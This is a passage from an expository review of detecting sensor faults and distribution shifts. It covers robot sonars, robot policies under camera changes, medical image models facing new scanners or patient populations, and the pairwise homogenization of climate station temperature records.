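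*Detection of Faulty Sensors Based on a Dynamic Bayesian Network* (2026) shows what happens when several sensors fail together. A simulated robot with 13 sonars drives through a doorway. When the program detects an improbable reading, it removes that sonar from its calculations. The table gives the percentage of attempts that failed when some of the sonars were frozen.

| Frozen sonars | No fault detection | Program identifies the faulty sonars | Program is told which are faulty |
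|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 44.2% | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 67.4% | 49.4% | 7.0% |

The robot could usually cross with only eight working sonars if it knew which ones worked. Most of the failures with five frozen sonars therefore came from misidentifying which ones were frozen.

The study also ran a test in which no sonars were faulty but a second robot got in the way. It describes sensor information in such a setting as temporarily incorrect, but a moving robot is a real obstacle, so the change was in the world. Fault detection, which treats the readings as suspect, reduced failed attempts from 39 per cent to 26.8 per cent at best. A larger drop, to 7.2 per cent, came when both robots also slowed down near each other and the second backed away if they came too close.

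Damage to a robot's body can also change its sensor readings while the sensors remain accurate. In *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments*, Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni (2026) trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct readings from a healthy four-legged robot, and treated badly reconstructed readings as signs of damage. For a robot that had lost a front leg, this method flagged 97 to 99.9 per cent of samples, depending on the leg, but it also flagged 16 to 18 per cent of samples from the healthy robot. Since the network learned only what healthy readings look like, a faulty position sensor could raise the same alarm as a missing leg.

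### Faults without a model of the robot

All these methods need examples of healthy operation or some knowledge of how the equipment fits together. In *Fault detection and isolation from uninterpreted data in robotic sensorimotor cascades*, Censi, Håkansson and Murray (2012) ask which faults a robot can detect without either. Their robot receives streams of numbers but no information about which come from a camera or what its commands do.

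They define a sensor element, such as one pixel, as faulty if it gives no information about the robot's commands. When the robot turns, the image moves across a working pixel in a way that depends on the turn. A dead pixel stays the same, and a random one changes whether or not the robot moves. If *u* is the current command, *y* is the history of all readings and *y₋ᵢ* is the same history without element *i*, the usefulness of that element is the distance between

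*p(u | y)* and *p(u | y₋ᵢ)*.

A pixel has zero usefulness if removing it leaves the probabilities of the commands unchanged. In practice, Censi and colleagues learn a simple model of how commands change the readings and measure how well it predicts each reading. They tested this on a robot with two cameras, one of which looked through a mirror. The method found the parts of the image that showed the robot's frame and wheels, as well as the border between the two pictures. On another robot, it found the range readings that vibrating antennas blocked.

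It also marked some very distant points as useless, although the pixels that recorded them were working. A range sensor that reads half a metre too far would count as healthy, because it still responds to every movement. The definition therefore identifies readings that don't help to infer the robot's movement, and these are not always the incorrect readings.

The researchers also measured when the robot's commands as a whole stopped matching its sensor readings. This signal rose both when the robot drove over a bump and when its software carried out commands late, so it detected unexpected events but did not distinguish causes in the world from causes in the robot.

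### Control programs whose cameras change

A robot's policy is the program that turns its observations into actions. Researchers increasingly test how policies perform when only the observations change. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates changes in *p(o|s)*, such as a moved camera, from changes in *p(s′|s, a)*, the way the world responds to actions. These are changes in *g* and *f* in the notation used here. One method it tested, PIE-G, performed fairly well under larger changes in colour and background but got much worse as the camera moved further. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for such tests, also sorts changes by where they enter the system, but notes that moving an object can affect the world's dynamics and the reward as well as the observations.

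In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of changes in the world and changes in the sensors. They tested 14 pretrained policies for robot arms on 8,000 pairs of simulated tasks. Both runs in a pair used the same actions up to a certain point, and then one change occurred in the second run only. Moving the target or its destination lowered the success rate by 21 to 52 percentage points, and shifting the camera or adding sensor noise lowered it by 13 to 50 points.

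A policy could be much more vulnerable to one kind of change than to the other. HiMem-WAM lost 40 points when objects moved and 13 when the observations changed, while DiT4DiT lost 27 points when objects moved and 50 when the observations changed.

A robot must reach somewhere new when its target moves, but when only the camera moves, it should reinterpret the picture and keep reaching for the same place. The success rates don't show whether a failed policy mistook one change for the other, since it could also have failed because it had never seen such a picture. To tell these two causes apart for three policies, Zhang and colleagues also started some runs with the camera already in its new position.

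| Policy | Original camera | Camera moves during the task | New position from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 12.4% | 1.3% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 72.6% | 68.8% |

X-VLA almost always failed when it was given only the new view, so most of its difficulty came from the view itself rather than from the switch. It did better when it started with the original camera, probably because the robot could make some progress before the view changed.

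The researchers also tried to repair noisy images before X-VLA received them. On 300 tasks, noise had reduced its success rate from 66.7 to 40.7 per cent. Repairing only the images that looked corrupted raised the rate to 47.7 per cent, and repairing every image raised it to 47.3 per cent. Diagnosing which images needed repair brought no clear benefit, because the repair did little harm to clean ones. A correction for a moved camera, however, would distort the view if the camera had not moved.

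Another approach avoids relying on the changed sensors. Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, trained policies that receive only their past actions and rewards, which are scores for how well they are doing. Suppose the reward rises as an agent on a line gets closer to its goal. If the agent steps to the right and the reward rises, the goal is to the right, whatever the camera shows. A policy trained on a racing game seen from above could therefore drive the same track in a three-dimensional view without retraining.

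In three simulated tasks, these policies reached 95, 66 and 70 per cent of the performance of policies that saw the full state. They need a reward whose changes are informative almost everywhere, and their performance falls as the task gains dimensions. In one simple task, it fell from 99 per cent of the maximum in one dimension to 57 per cent in six.

The approach works only if the reward stays accurate when the observations change. In a test in simulated buildings, Byrd and colleagues calculated the reward from the robot's position relative to a recorded route. A real robot would have to estimate that position with sensors, which can also fail. Rewards calculated from video can change with the camera. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026), switching to a second camera's view of the same run changed the reward by 18.5 per cent for one learned reward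 model and 3.2 per cent for another.

*Learning to Undo* (2026) includes tests in which the coordinate frame rotates or the agent receives ten times as many sensor values. Like Byrd and colleagues' experiments, these tests keep the underlying task the same by design, so a method can attribute every difference to the observations. An agent in the field would first have to find out whether the world had also changed.

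### What injected faults leave out

Injected faults can be much easier to diagnose than faults that arise in the field. The slowest drift that Balaban and colleagues injected, 0.005 °F per second, amounts to 10 °C an hour, whereas a real resistance thermometer may take a year to drift by several degrees. A detector that looks for a slope within a few seconds or minutes would almost certainly miss the real drift.

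Faults are also much more common in experiments than in most deployed systems. Khalastchi and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 0.028 in their flight simulator. Suppose a detector finds every fault and has that false-alarm rate for each reading. If one reading in 10,000 is faulty, which is about the highest rate that fits the cleanest data set described by Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan, the detector will raise about 280 false alarms for every real fault. Operators who receive that many will probably start to ignore the alarms.

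Balaban and colleagues added sensor faults after the actuator had finished running, so its controller never reacted to the false readings. In a working system, the controller may react in a way that hides the fault, as a thermostat can when its thermometer is offset. The simulated flights of Khalastchi and colleagues are more realistic in this respect, because the autopilot flew by the faulty instruments.

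Most of these experiments also lack local events in the world, which can matter most. The network in the Alps exists to warn of falling rock. If a single slab began to tilt, only the relations between its clinometer and the other sensors would change, and the system's rules would point to a faulty clinometer. With two clinometers on the slab, a real movement should appear in both, while a fault in one would not affect the other.

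## Experiments with image models when the scanner or the patients change

Hospitals that use trained models to read scans need to know why a model's outputs have changed. Suppose a model that used to flag 5 per cent of mammograms as suspicious starts to flag 8 per cent. A new scanner may have changed how healthy tissue looks, or more of the women may have cancer. The hospital should correct the scores if the scanner is the cause, but the same correction would hide some cancers if more women are ill.

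In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect breast cancer. They set its threshold so that, on one manufacturer's scanner, sensitivity (the share of cancers it flags) equalled specificity (the share of healthy images it does not flag). On a second manufacturer's scanner, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was only 0.295, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network still ranked cancerous images above healthy ones well, so the problem was the threshold.

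Their correction matches the new scores to the old distribution. A score at the 90th percentile on the new scanner, for example, becomes the 90th-percentile score from the old one. This raised the result from 0.295 to 0.651 without any diagnoses from the new scanner. But after matching, the network flags about the same share of images as it did on the old scanner, however many of the women have cancer. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues therefore assume that cancer is about equally common in both groups. They advise against automatic correction when too little is known about the cause of the shift.

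If prevalence has changed, the hospital should instead recalculate the model's probabilities for the new proportion of ill patients. In their later paper on identifying shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues warn that this can make the probabilities much worse if the shift actually came from a new scanner.

### How the method identifies a shift

The method compares new, undiagnosed images with a reference set of diagnosed images like those used to validate the model. It begins with two tests.

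The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the model's outputs. If *F(t)* is the share of images that score *t* or less, the test statistic is the largest gap between the old and new shares:

*D* = max over *t* of |*F*_ref(*t*) − *F*_new(*t*)|.

For example, if 80 per cent of the old scores but only 65 per cent of the new ones are 0.3 or less, *D* is at least 0.15. The method runs this test once for each class.

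The other test compares the images themselves. An encoder, which is a neural network, converts each image into a list of features *z*. The similarity of two images is

*k(z, z′)* = exp(−‖*z − z′*‖² / 2*σ*),

which is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant *σ* is the median distance between images. The squared maximum mean discrepancy is then

MMD² = (average *k* within the reference set) + (average *k* within the new set) − 2 × (average *k* between the sets).

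If the average similarity is 0.6 within each set of images and 0.5 between the two sets, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. It averages zero when both sets come from the same distribution. The method estimates how large MMD² can get by chance by pooling the images, splitting them at random into two sets many times, and recalculating MMD² for each split.

A yes-or-no diagnosis requires three tests, two on outputs and one on features, so the method divides the usual significance level of 0.05 by three.

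If any test finds a shift, the method estimates the new prevalence. Let *wᵢ* be the new proportion of class *i* divided by the old one, and *p(i|x)* the model's probability that image *x* belongs to class *i*. The method looks for the ratios that come closest to satisfying

*P*_ref(*i*) = average over the new images of *p(i|x)* / Σⱼ *wⱼ p(j|x)*.

Suppose the proportion of ill patients rises from 10 to 30 per cent and the model is always certain and correct. The ratio for illness is then 3. The 30 per cent of new images that show illness each contribute 1/3 to the average, which gives the old proportion of 10 per cent.

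This calculation assumes that each class still looks the same. Roschewitz and colleagues told their reviewers that the wrong definition of prevalence shift in their paper was a typo.

The method then resamples the reference set so that 30 per cent of its patients are ill, and repeats the tests. Here, "covariate shift" means any change in the characteristics of the images.

| Result after resampling | Diagnosis |
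|---|---|
| Features no longer differ | Prevalence shift |
| Features still differ; outputs differed before but no longer do | Both prevalence shift and covariate shift |
| Features still differ; outputs either still differ or never did | Covariate shift only |

If a new scanner raises the scores of healthy patients, the method may wrongly estimate that prevalence has risen. Adding ill patients to the reference set could then make the outputs match, and the method would report both shifts even though only the scanner had changed. One of the paper's reviewers similarly objected that, without diagnoses, it is hard to tell a change in prevalence from a model that works poorly on new images.

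### Detection and identification rates

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on public collections of chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They created shifts by choosing which real images went into the new set, for instance by changing the proportion from each scanner. For each setting, they drew samples 200 times and counted how often the method was right.

The two tests detected different changes. The table gives their detection rates for 1,000 chest X-rays from one collection. The researchers reported these rates in their reply to the reviewers.

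| What changed | Output test | Feature test |
|---|---|---|
| How common pneumonia was | 100% | 65% |
| Scanner | 75% | 100% |
| Proportion of women | 5% | 100% |

The two tests together detected nearly all of these changes. The gap between the output test and the feature tests was wider in mammography. With 250 exams, the output test detected only 25 per cent of scanner changes, while feature tests detected at least 80 per cent with every encoder except one with random weights.

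A model trained to find pneumonia learns to ignore much of what distinguishes one scanner from another, so a new scanner may barely affect its outputs. Encoders trained without diagnoses or other labels retain more of this information. When the proportion of women in one set of X-rays fell from 44 to 25 per cent, two encoders trained with labels missed the change even in large samples. Encoders trained without labels detected 85 per cent of such changes with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. Because these encoders are more sensitive, a test on their features can also flag a change that does not harm the diagnostic model.

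When there was no shift, the tests raised false alarms about 5 per cent of the time, as intended, and somewhat more often for mammograms. The next table shows how often the whole method correctly identified the kind of shift.

| What changed | Size of new set | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 images | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 images | 95% |
| Scanner or image source | 500 images, or 250 mammography exams | 89% |
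| Prevalence and proportion of women | 1,000 images | 97% and 75% in two X-ray collections |
| Prevalence and scanner or image source | 1,000 images | 100% for retinas, 79% for mammograms, 77% for X-rays |

Accuracy fell when the shift was slight, when the new set was small and, in several collections, when two things changed at once. The last case matters in practice because a new scanner often arrives together with new patients, for example when a hospital opens another clinic. Another reviewer pointed out that the researchers had not tested any corrections, so the experiments show that the method can identify a shift, but not that acting on the result improves diagnosis.

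### One category for scanners and patients

The answer "covariate shift" does not identify the cause. The researchers counted it as correct both when the scanner changed, which is a change in the sensor, and when the proportion of women changed, which is a change in the world. The retinal photographs mix the two kinds of change. Their three sources used different cameras but also came from different countries (India, France and the United States), so the perfect score on these photographs does not show that the method can recognise a new camera.

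Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot separate changes in the population from changes in how the images were acquired. In their work on *dashi*, a software library for analysing shifts in health data, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) give changes in patient demographics and in laboratory testing protocols as examples of the same category of shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) shows that several causes can produce a covariate shift even in a simple setting.

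*Causality matters in medical imaging* makes a finer distinction between acquisition shift, which comes from scanners and imaging protocols, and manifestation shift, in which a disease changes the body differently. Either shift can leave a difference in features after resampling. A model should adjust to a new scanner by recovering its old features, but it may need to learn new ones if the disease itself looks different.

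Records of patients' ages and sexes and of the scanner used would help, and Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding such information, but it is not always enough. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) describes measuring noise and fine detail directly from the pixels of CT scans. Fine detail affected how reliably a model measured lung nodules, and noise affected how well it detected them, but the information stored with the scans did not fully capture either property. But noise in a CT scan also depends on the patient's size, so even a measurement from the pixels can mix up changes in the scanner with changes in the patients.

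In real hospital data, the scanner can be a clue to the diagnosis. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (Pritha, Wang and Hu, 2026) studied 460 liver scans from three MRI scanners. The share of patients with cirrhosis, severe scarring of the liver, was 38, 61 and 52 per cent on the three scanners. A model could therefore predict cirrhosis better than chance by recognising the scanner, and every set of image features tested contained enough information to recognise it. Standard corrections, which adjust each feature's average and spread on each scanner, did not remove that information.

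This overlap also hid a fault in the input pipeline. Software that was supposed to crop each image around the liver had produced an empty crop in 115 of the 460 exams. When the training data included all three scanners, one model's AUROC for cirrhosis on the third scanner was 0.726. (AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one.) When Pritha and colleagues left that scanner out of the training data, the AUROC fell to 0.171, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. They found the fault while looking for the cause of this drop. In simulations, other faults of this kind also barely changed the evaluation results when the training data included every scanner.

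Causal attribution can separate only causes that the researchers put into the causal graph. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) used Shapley values to divide a model's loss of accuracy between image acquisition and the experts who outlined lesions by hand. The data covered 53 patients with multiple sclerosis from four centres. When the model moved to a new centre, acquisition accounted for 6.5 per cent and the experts for 2.6 per cent. When only the expert changed, acquisition accounted for 1.6 per cent and the expert for 7.4 per cent.

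The method attributed the larger share to the intended cause each time, but the results varied widely, with standard deviations of 5.8 to 9.1. It also doesn't assign a separate share to differences between patients, so if the new centre's patients had different lesions, it could attribute the effect to acquisition.

### The same tissue on several scanners

Scanning the same tissue on different machines shows what effect the scanner has, because the tissue stays the same. In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 480 regions of tissue, from 48 glass slides, on each of five scanners. When they plotted all the images without matching them by tissue, variation between tissues hid the scanners' effect, and the scanners overlapped so much that one could easily have concluded that there was no major difference. When they compared each image with one of the same tissue from a reference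 scanner, the features from the different scanners separated clearly.

Matched images also show how much a scanner affects a model's output. Ryu and colleagues trained a network to outline cancer and compared its outlines of the same tissue on different scanners. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap between outlines was 85 on average and 76 for the worst pair of scanners. Training the network to draw the same outline when an image's colours and style changed raised these figures to as much as 90 and 85.

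Scans of living patients are harder to match. *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners* (2026) uses 15 volunteers who travelled between nine sites for 126 sessions in total, though some did not complete every scan. *HARP* (2026) instead uses phantoms, which are manufactured objects with stable properties that imitate brain tissue. A phantom serves the same purpose as the bath of melting ice for thermometer A, if the scanner affects the phantom and the patient in the same way.

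Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, use a few matched scans to learn how scanners alter features, which helps them correct later slides that only one machine has scanned. For a new slide, their method estimates the correction for one region from nine others on the same slide. The correction reduced the distance from the reference scanner's features by 16 to 39 per cent.

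Hou and Huang replaced the nine regions with regions from another slide on the same scanner to find out how much the slide itself contributed. Only 6 to 9 per cent of the benefit depended on using the same slide. They caution that the features they attribute to scanners may include biological variation, and they did not test whether the correction improves diagnosis on real slides.

### Restoring a model's old features

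The histogram-matching repair of Eastwood and colleagues, which they call feature restoration, needs no matched scans. For each feature, it minimises

½ KL(old ‖ new) + ½ KL(new ‖ old),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the histograms. It does the same for the network's raw score for each class. The improved version adjusts the network's early layers first, because they respond to simple patterns such as edges, and correcting them is often enough.

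Altered colours, blurring and other distortions reduced a network's accuracy on handwritten characters from 89.4 to 29.5 per cent, and restoration raised it to 86.1 per cent. In a more realistic test, a network trained to recognise tumours in tissue from one hospital was 99.3 per cent accurate there but averaged only 55.8 per cent at four others. Restoration raised this average to 89.7 per cent. Updating only the averages and variances that the network uses to scale its features raised it to 84.0 per cent, so much of the gain did not require the full method.

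Pritha and colleagues found no such benefit when they applied simpler corrections to tissue images from the same family of data sets. They adjusted the features of pretrained encoders without retraining the encoders, which may explain the difference.

Restoration can go wrong when the world has changed. Eastwood and colleagues tested it on a network that had learned to recognise objects in computer-generated pictures and then had to recognise them in real ones. Cars made up 8 per cent of the first set and 19 per cent of the second, so restoring the old proportions exactly would mean misclassifying 11 of every 19 cars. The first version of the method reached 73.7 per cent accuracy on these data, and 82.8 per cent when the researchers made every class equally common in both sets. A competing method that does not match histograms improved only from 82.9 to 85.0 per cent, so most of restoration's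 gain probably came from removing the change in proportions.

A hospital with a higher cancer rate than the training hospital could have the same problem. Eastwood and colleagues recommend restoration when the imaging or staining may differ but the populations have similar cancer rates. Users therefore have to know that the rates are similar before they apply restoration.

The researchers could check the repair directly on the handwritten characters because they had each character in both its original and its distorted form. The repair reduced the average difference between the two versions' features from 3.2 to 1.2. A hospital could make a similar check by rescanning some old slides on its new scanner. If the features of the old and new scans matched without any repair, the scanner would not be the cause of the shift.

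## Climate records and the removal of instrument changes

Nobody can measure the air of 1950 with a modern thermometer, so climatologists have to find old instrument changes in the readings themselves, often decades later. Over the past century, weather services have moved stations, replaced thermometers and their shelters, and changed the hour at which observers take readings. *Benchmarking homogenization algorithms for monthly data* (Venema, Mestre and colleagues, 2012) reports that Western temperature records contain a detectable break roughly every 15 to 20 years. A typical break is often comparable in size to the climate change of the whole twentieth century. Climatologists call the removal of these breaks homogenization.

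### Comparing each station with its neighbours

*Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons* (Menne and Williams, 2009) describes the method that NOAA uses. Nearby stations experience almost the same changes in climate, so a lasting change in the difference between two stations' readings probably comes from one of the stations. Alippi and colleagues' system for sensor networks uses the same logic.

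Suppose weather stations P, Q and R are in a valley that warms by 0.3 °C from one decade to the next. Between the decades, staff move Q to a sunnier spot, where its thermometer reads 0.6 °C higher.

| | First decade | Second decade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10.0 °C | 10.3 °C | +0.3 |
| Q | 12.0 °C | 12.9 °C | +0.9 |
| R | 9.0 °C | 9.3 °C | +0.3 |
| Q minus P | 2.0 | 2.6 | +0.6 |
| Q minus R | 3.0 | 3.6 | +0.6 |
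| P minus R | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The algorithm first subtracts the monthly readings of neighbouring stations from one another, which removes the valley's warming along with most of its weather. It compares each real station with up to 40 well-correlated neighbours, including, where possible, at least seven with data in any given month.

It then looks for breaks in each series of differences. It rescales the series to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and for every possible date *v* in a series of *n* months it calculates

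*T(v) = v · z₁² + (n − v) · z₂²*,

where *z₁* is the average before the date and *z₂* the average after it. The date with the largest *T* is the most likely break. If the monthly differences between Q and P normally vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the move gives a *T* of about 64 over the 240 months. Random series of that length with no break exceed about 10 only one time in twenty. After finding a break, the algorithm repeats the test on the months before and after it, and it also checks whether a steady trend would fit the differences better than a step.

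A break in Q minus P could come from either station, so the algorithm counts it against both. Q gets two counts for that date, and P and R get one each. The algorithm attributes the break to the station with the most counts, cancels the counts that this station caused for its neighbours, and repeats until no station has more than one count.

Because of noise, the estimated date of a break differs slightly from pair to pair. If Q's station history records a move close enough to these dates, the algorithm uses the recorded date. Otherwise, it uses the most common estimate. It also tests recorded changes that were too small for it to find without a recorded date.

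Finally, it estimates the size of the break from each pair and takes the median. It requires at least three estimates, so the valley would need a fourth station. By convention, it leaves the latest readings alone and shifts the earlier ones. This raises Q's first-decade temperature from 12.0 to 12.6 °C, so Q shows the same 0.3 °C of warming as its neighbours.

The readings would also fit a valley that warmed by 0.9 °C while P and R both began to read 0.6 °C too low. As with the three thermometers in a room, the method selects the explanation with one fault over the one with two.

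Many older methods compare a station with the average of its neighbours, so a break at any neighbour affects the average. Menne and Williams simulated a station without breaks whose five neighbours had two breaks each. The method based on averages found at least one false break at the station every time, while the pairwise method correctly found none 95 per cent of the time.

### Tests on artificial records

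Nobody knows where all the breaks in real records are, so researchers test these methods on artificial records. Menne and Williams simulated 1,000 groups of 21 stations, each with a century of monthly readings and about five breaks. The algorithm found 67 per cent of the breaks, and 7 per cent of the breaks it reported were false. Most of the breaks it missed were small. Adjustment reduced the typical error in a station's trend by 84 per cent. When the researchers also added gradual drifts to about 60 per cent of the stations, the share of false breaks rose to 20 per cent and the reduction in trend error fell to 74 per cent.

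A European project ran a blind test of 13 algorithms. Venema simulated networks of 5, 9 or 15 stations with the statistical properties of real European records, inserted breaks, and revealed them only after the other participants had returned their adjusted data. The table shows some of Venema and colleagues' temperature results, with trend errors in °C per century.

| Method | Breaks found | Break-free years wrongly flagged | Trend error, single stations | Trend error, regional averages |
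|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | – | – | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| PRODIGE | 35% | 2% | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| MASH | 63% | 9% | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| ACMANT | 50% | 3% | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| NOAA's pairwise method | 34% | under 1% | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| PMFred, which uses no neighbours | 21% | 1% | 2.52 | 1.15 |

PRODIGE and NOAA's method found about the same share of breaks, but PRODIGE left less than half as much error in the trends of individual stations. Counts of hits and false alarms are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the adjusted record. MASH's false alarms are not quite comparable with those of the other methods, because it reports separate breaks for different calendar months.

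The method that did not use neighbouring stations doubled the errors. It has to separate climate changes from instrument changes using only one station's readings. The complicated regional trends in the simulated data may have made this harder than usual.

NOAA's method found only half the share of breaks that it had found in its developers' own test. Dunn, Willett and colleagues (2014) suggest in *Pairwise homogeneity assessment of HadISD* that the small networks may be partly responsible, because the method was designed for networks of thousands of stations.

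### Whether adjustment can create a trend

Adjustment raises the warming trend in United States maximum temperatures, and the size of the country's warming has been scientifically and politically controversial. A critic could suspect that the adjustment algorithm produces warming whatever data it receives. Williams, Menne and Thorne (2012) tested this blind in *Benchmarking the performance of pairwise homogenization of surface temperatures*. Thorne used climate models to create eight artificial versions of the US network and inserted errors into them. Williams and Menne, who had developed the algorithm, ran the standard version and 100 others with randomly chosen settings, without knowing what the errors were.

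One artificial network had no errors, and no version of the algorithm moved its national trend away from the true one. In four others, the errors produced false warming, and every version of the algorithm lowered the trend towards the true value. In at least one of these four, the standard version removed more than 95 per cent of the error.

The algorithm did worst on a network with a break every ten years on average. Most of the breaks were small, and many were in the same direction. Every version of the algorithm corrected the trend in the right direction but not far enough. The breaks it misses in such a network tend to share a direction, so they leave a false trend. They also distort the neighbours' records that the algorithm uses to estimate the breaks it does find. The algorithm is therefore more likely to leave part of a false trend in place than to create one.

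The real US record contains two widespread changes of this kind. Many observers changed the time of day they read their thermometers, which produced false cooling. In the 1980s, many stations also replaced glass thermometers with electronic ones, which gave lower daily maximums and higher daily minimums. NOAA corrects for the observation times first, then applies the pairwise algorithm, which can reduce a warming trend as well as increase it. For 1979 to 2010, the algorithm raised the trend in maximum temperatures from 0.18 to 0.27 °C per decade, taking the median of all versions, but lowered the trend in minimum temperatures from 0.31 to 0.25 °C per decade.

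Other records of the same period agree with the adjusted data. Vose, Applequist and colleagues (2012), in *An Intercomparison of Temperature Trends in the U.S. Historical Climatology Network*, compared the adjusted US trend with six reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather by combining a weather model with many kinds of observation. From 1979 to 2008, the warming trend was 0.327 °C per decade in the adjusted station data and averaged 0.342 °C per decade in the reanalyses.

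The US Climate Reference Network, which has three thermometers at each station, provides a more direct check. In *Evaluating the impact of U.S. Historical Climatology Network homogenization*, Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues compared older stations with nearby reference stations and found that adjustment brought the older stations' trends closer to those of the reference stations. The two networks had overlapped for only about a decade, so the comparison provides little evidence about adjustments to earlier readings.

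### The global land record

NOAA's algorithm, when testing for breaks, wrongly treats each month's difference between two stations as independent of the last. If one station is unusually warm compared with its neighbour this month, it is likely to be so next month too, and a run of such months can look like a break. Chan, Gebbie and Huybers (2024) measured the effect in *An Improved Ensemble of Land Surface Air Temperatures Since 1880*, using simulations with 8,142 inserted breaks. As the correlation between successive months rose from 0 to 0.4, false alarms rose from 573 to 1,972, and the number of breaks the algorithm found fell from 6,334 to 5,715.

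Chan and colleagues made two revised versions. The first raises the threshold for detecting a break when successive months are more strongly correlated, which removed 930 of the 1,972 false alarms. The second chooses all the breaks in a series together instead of one at a time, and was slightly more accurate than the first.

They applied both versions, with 50 combinations of settings each, to almost 28,000 stations around the world. The adjustments raised the land warming trend from 1880 to 2022 by 0.16 °C per century relative to the raw data, with a 95 per cent range of 0.12 to 0.19.

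| Estimate | Land warming from 1880–1900 to 2010–2022 |
|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.65 °C (1.62 to 1.69) |
| Berkeley Earth | 1.66 °C |
| NOAA | 1.70 °C |
| CRUTEM5 | 1.50 °C (1.27 to 1.72) |

Over this period, 0.16 °C per century amounts to about 0.2 °C, so the raw readings already show roughly seven-eighths of the warming that Chan and colleagues estimate. Berkeley Earth splits a station's record at each break and treats the pieces as separate stations, so it never adjusts a reading. But it finds the breaks in much the same way as NOAA, so its agreement with Chan and colleagues is only partly independent. CRUTEM5 relies on adjustments by national and regional projects, and its wider range also allows for errors that Chan and colleagues' range omits.

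Station histories give the revised method some support. Recorded station moves coincided with detected breaks 15 percentage points more often than they would have by chance, and recorded instrument changes 11 points more often. However, only about 10,000 stations have a record of any possible change, and more than 99 per cent of them are in the United States or on US-affiliated islands. More than 90 per cent of the detected breaks match no recorded move or instrument change, so nobody can confirm most of the adjustments this way.

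The results are also less certain for small areas than for the world. The two revised versions typically differ by 0.02 °C in the global adjustment for a given year, but by 0.26 °C within a single grid cell of five degrees of latitude and longitude. Willett, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *A framework for benchmarking of homogenisation algorithm performance on the global scale*, think better methods are highly unlikely to overturn the finding of global warming but could greatly change some local and regional trends.

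### Changes that neighbours cannot reveal

Suppose the weather service replaces the thermometers at P, Q and R on the same day, and the new ones all read 0.6 °C too low. The differences between the stations stay the same, so the algorithm finds no break and leaves a false cooling of 0.6 °C in the record. Menne and Williams acknowledge that their method fails if every station changes on exactly the same date. Dunn and colleagues warn that this may be a problem in large countries that replace their instruments quickly, because all of a station's neighbours may change with it.

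The switch to electronic thermometers in the United States was easier to detect because it took several years and involved only about two-thirds of the stations. In Williams and colleagues' blind test, the algorithm could correct similar changes at 70 per cent of stations within seven years. If every station had switched at once, climatologists would have needed other evidence, such as readings from old and new thermometers running side by side. Williams and colleagues note that such overlaps are rare. NOAA's correction for observation times would still work if every station changed its observation time at once, because it uses each station's history and its own readings instead of comparing neighbours.

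Gradual drift causes a different problem, because correcting only the sudden changes can create a false trend. At Cheesman, Colorado, minimum temperatures repeatedly climbed relative to those at neighbouring stations, sometimes by more than 4 °C in five years, and then dropped back. An early version of the algorithm removed the drops but kept the climbs, which added up to an impossible warming trend. About 15 to 20 per cent of the adjusted US series had unrealistic trends of this kind. Menne and Williams therefore changed the algorithm to compare only the average levels before and after each break. The climbs and drops remain in Cheesman's adjusted record, but its long-term trend now matches its neighbours'.

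This solution also removes some real warming. If a town grows up around a station, the station's thermometer may correctly show that the air there has warmed. Climatologists treat the difference from neighbouring stations as an error because they want the station to represent the surrounding region. Someone studying how towns affect temperature would need the trend that the algorithm removes.

Where stations are sparse, a station may have too few neighbours for comparison. Dunn and colleagues could not process 252 of 6,103 stations worldwide because the stations had too few suitable neighbours or their records were too short. Even when the algorithm finds a break, it needs several neighbours without breaks around the same date to estimate the break's size. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, the original algorithm adjusted only 55 per cent of the breaks it identified. They found that repeating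 the adjustment step helps, because neighbours it has already corrected can then serve as references.

A station also shares less of its weather with distant neighbours, so the differences between their records are noisier. Venema (2020), in *Break detection is deceptive*, compares the standard deviation of the breaks with that of the noise. For yearly averages, the ratio is 3 to 4 in Germany and about 5 in the United States. When it falls to about 0.5, the break dates chosen by the method behind PRODIGE and ACMANT explain the real breaks no better than random dates would.

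The statistical test can still give a significant result in noisy data, because the series does contain breaks. But the algorithm tries many combinations of dates and keeps the one that produces the largest steps, and here that choice depends mostly on the noise. Venema found that neither a stricter nor a looser threshold helped. Even small errors in the dates make the adjusted record considerably worse.

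The European blind test did not cover these conditions, because it imitated the density of stations in Europe. Venema also found that its inserted breaks were too large, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 °C compared with 0.6 °C in real records. The organisers had drawn a separate random offset for each period between breaks, but the size of a break is the difference between two offsets, so the breaks were about 1.4 times as large as intended. The test's results may therefore be too optimistic for sparse networks outside Europe.

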